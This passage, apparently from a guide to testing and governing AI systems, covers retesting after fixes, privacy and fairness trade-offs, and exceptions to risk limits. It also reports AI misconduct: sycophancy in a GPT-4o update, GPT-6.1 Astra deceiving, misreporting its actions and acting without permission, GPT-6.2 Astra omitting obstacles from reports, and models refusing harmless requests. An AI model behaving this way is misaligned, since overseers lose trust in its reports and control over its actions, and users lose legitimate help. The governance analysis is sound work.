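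After the supplier removes the guide, staff rerun the questions that failed. They then ask new ones, in case the fix works only for the wording that revealed the fault, and rerun the whole fixed test set to check whether anything else has got worse. If the limit for wrong answers about deposits is 2%, 11 or fewer wrong answers to 1,000 new questions would show compliance.

Staff then look for the same fault elsewhere, because the refund agent might use the same search software and other old guides might still be in the document store. Staff should also ask why the tests before the update missed the problem. If the fixed test set contained only four questions about deposits, it needs more of them.

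### How one fix can cause another failure

Differentially private training, which limits what a model reveals about any one record, can reduce accuracy most for small groups. Suppose one training step uses 980 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, and each record can shift the model by at most one unit. Group A can then shift the model by up to 980 units and group B by up to 20. If the method adds 10 units of random noise, the noise is about 1% of group A's maximum shift but half of group B's.

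Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found this effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). Their private model for classifying gender from photographs was much less accurate for Black faces than for white faces, and the gap was larger than in the non-private version. The effect is avoidable in some cases. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada and colleagues privately fine-tuned models that had already been trained on other images. Accuracy was within a few percent of the best non-private results on four datasets, and the gaps between groups in their medical models were no larger than in non-private ones. A supplier that trains a scoring model from scratch shouldn't assume it will match these results.

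Reducing bias can also weaken privacy. To lower its error rate for a small group, a model may have to fit that group's few training records more closely, which makes those records easier to identify. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2021) found that fairness constraints increased leakage about the disadvantaged groups they were meant to help. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Tian and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual attacks worked poorly against fairness-adjusted models that make yes-or-no predictions, but that comparing a model's answers before and after the adjustment revealed more. A company that keeps the old version in case it needs to switch back should therefore not leave it open to outside queries.

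Strengthening a model's refusals can make it reject harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) measured this with 250 safe questions, such as how to "kill" a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with Meta's original safety instructions and 14% without. Meta later stopped recommending those instructions as the default, so the 38% figure doesn't describe the model as Meta now advises people to use it, and it is weak evidence about newer models. But the trade-off remains. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed what those two models refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A customer whose legitimate requests resemble ones the models refuse would need to test those requests again.

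### Why separate thresholds may be unlawful

If reliable applicants in one ethnic group get low scores more often, the supplier could equalise the error rates by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose the system rejects applicants in group C if their predicted risk of arrears is above 20%, but rejects those in group D only if it is above 25%. Two applicants with a predicted risk of 22%, one from each group, would then get different decisions because of their ethnicity.

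Setting separate thresholds by ethnicity can be intentional discrimination even if the aim is to reduce a disparity. In US employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly bans different cut-off scores based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Fair Housing Act bans landlords from refusing people or offering them different terms because of race. In Great Britain, treating someone less favourably because of race is direct discrimination, even if the motive is good. Separate thresholds also require the system to know each applicant's ethnicity when it makes the decision, although the company collected that information only for testing.

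A change that applies to everyone, such as accepting a guarantor from any applicant with a risk between 20% and 30%, is safer. The company should still test the effect on each group, since some groups may find it harder to provide a guarantor.

### A fix in one area triggers tests in the other five

A test result applies to the version tested, and a fix creates a new version, so earlier results no longer establish that the system is within its other limits. Staff can't reliably guess which measures will change, and a short automated test usually costs far less than a missed fault. By default, they should therefore retest the repaired area and run at least a short test in each of the other five. They can skip one of those five if they record why the fix can't affect it. For example, a change to rent software that shares no model, data or code with the message service doesn't require new gas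 tests.

In the letting example, the supplier not only removes the old deposit guide but also lets the message service look up a tenant's deposit, so that replies can state the exact amount. Accuracy improves. The other tests, with invented results, look like this:

| Area | What the fix might change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The service can now read deposit records | Ask for other invented tenants' details | 2 of 1,900 replies reveal a former flatmate's deposit |
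| Security | An attacker could misuse the lookup | Order 200 forbidden lookups | The software blocks all 200 |
| Bias | The lookup might fail for some names | Send 500 pairs of questions that differ only in the name | In 30 pairs only one reply is right: 24 for group A names, 6 for group B names |
| Safety | Longer instructions might displace the advice about gas | Send 7,200 messages about gas | No dangerous replies |
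| Competition law | Deposit records might reach the rent software | Trace where the data goes | They do not |

The privacy limit is zero, so the fix fails. The bias result is also very unlikely to be due to chance. Both faults come from searching by name, so the supplier switches to searching by account number and limits each lookup to the current tenancy. That creates another version, so the tests start again, this time including accuracy. If the second version also fails, the company should drop the lookup and let staff state the amounts.

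### Who may accept a risk above the limit

Sometimes a company has good reason to keep using a system that is over its limit. If the message service gets 6% of answers wrong, but suspending it would leave tenants waiting a week for any reply, keeping it running for a month may do less harm than suspending it. In that month, it would give about 500 more wrong answers than the limit allows.

The person who accepts a risk should not have targets that depend on the system. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This leaves a record when leaders reject advice, but those leaders also answer for revenue. In the letting company, the head of tenant services could request an exception, the risk manager could advise, and a director who doesn't manage the service's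 budget could decide.

The director should set an expiry date, such as 30 days, after which the system stops unless someone renews the exception. A second renewal should go to the full board, because repeated exceptions amount to a new limit. The record should contain:

- the result, the limit and the reason for the exception
- the number of people affected and how the company will protect them
- the name of the person who accepted the risk, and any objections
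- the expiry date, and the results that would end the exception sooner

Nobody in the company can authorise a breach of the law. A director may accept a small increase in wrong answers about parking, but may not allow the system to use rivals' confidential rents.

### When a limit may change

After a system fails a test, the company may learn something that justifies a new limit, but it may also just want the system to pass. It helps to ask whether the company would have made the same change if the system had passed. New evidence about harm can justify a change, but a 7% error rate isn't a reason to raise the limit from 5% to 8%.

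Changes to how staff count errors need the same scrutiny. Suppose that 22 of the 112 errors in March were misspelt street names that misled nobody. The company can reasonably stop counting them, which leaves 90 errors, or 5.6%, and makes the result undecided instead of over the limit. But it based its 5% limit on the 6% of answers that staff used to get wrong, so it must also stop counting misspellings in the old staff answers. That might reduce the staff figure to 5%, in which case the limit should fall too.

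Someone outside the team that runs the system should approve the change, which should apply only to later tests. The March report should keep its original outcome, with a note giving the result under the new rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a procedure for updating the policy among the features AI developers' safety policies share. Improvised changes are easier to spot when the procedure was written before a failure.

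### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some expert testers' doubts. OpenAI says it went ahead because users who had tried the model responded positively, and that this was "the wrong call". The testers' warning was vague. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for model behaviour had an entire section against sycophancy. But the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. After the failure, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even based on testers' judgement and even when user trials look good.

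In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

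The second decision was better because OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that mattered and acted on a bad result before customers were exposed, despite an imminent launch and a developer conference the next day. It did what it had promised in 2025, although one decision can't show that it always will.

In both cases, OpenAI judged its own product. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) argues that no private company should make this decision alone, because it loses customers by waiting and its competitors may be less careful. The developer has the best access to the model and can act fastest, which is a good reason to let it stop a release but a much weaker reason to let it alone decide that a release is safe.

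Jackson also reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. According to Mowshowitz, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because the model reported its actions inaccurately, so outsiders might wonder why OpenAI found this acceptable. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action, or the problem may have been much smaller in the new model. If OpenAI published its limits before testing and the results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra afterwards, outsiders could check whether it had applied the same standard to both.
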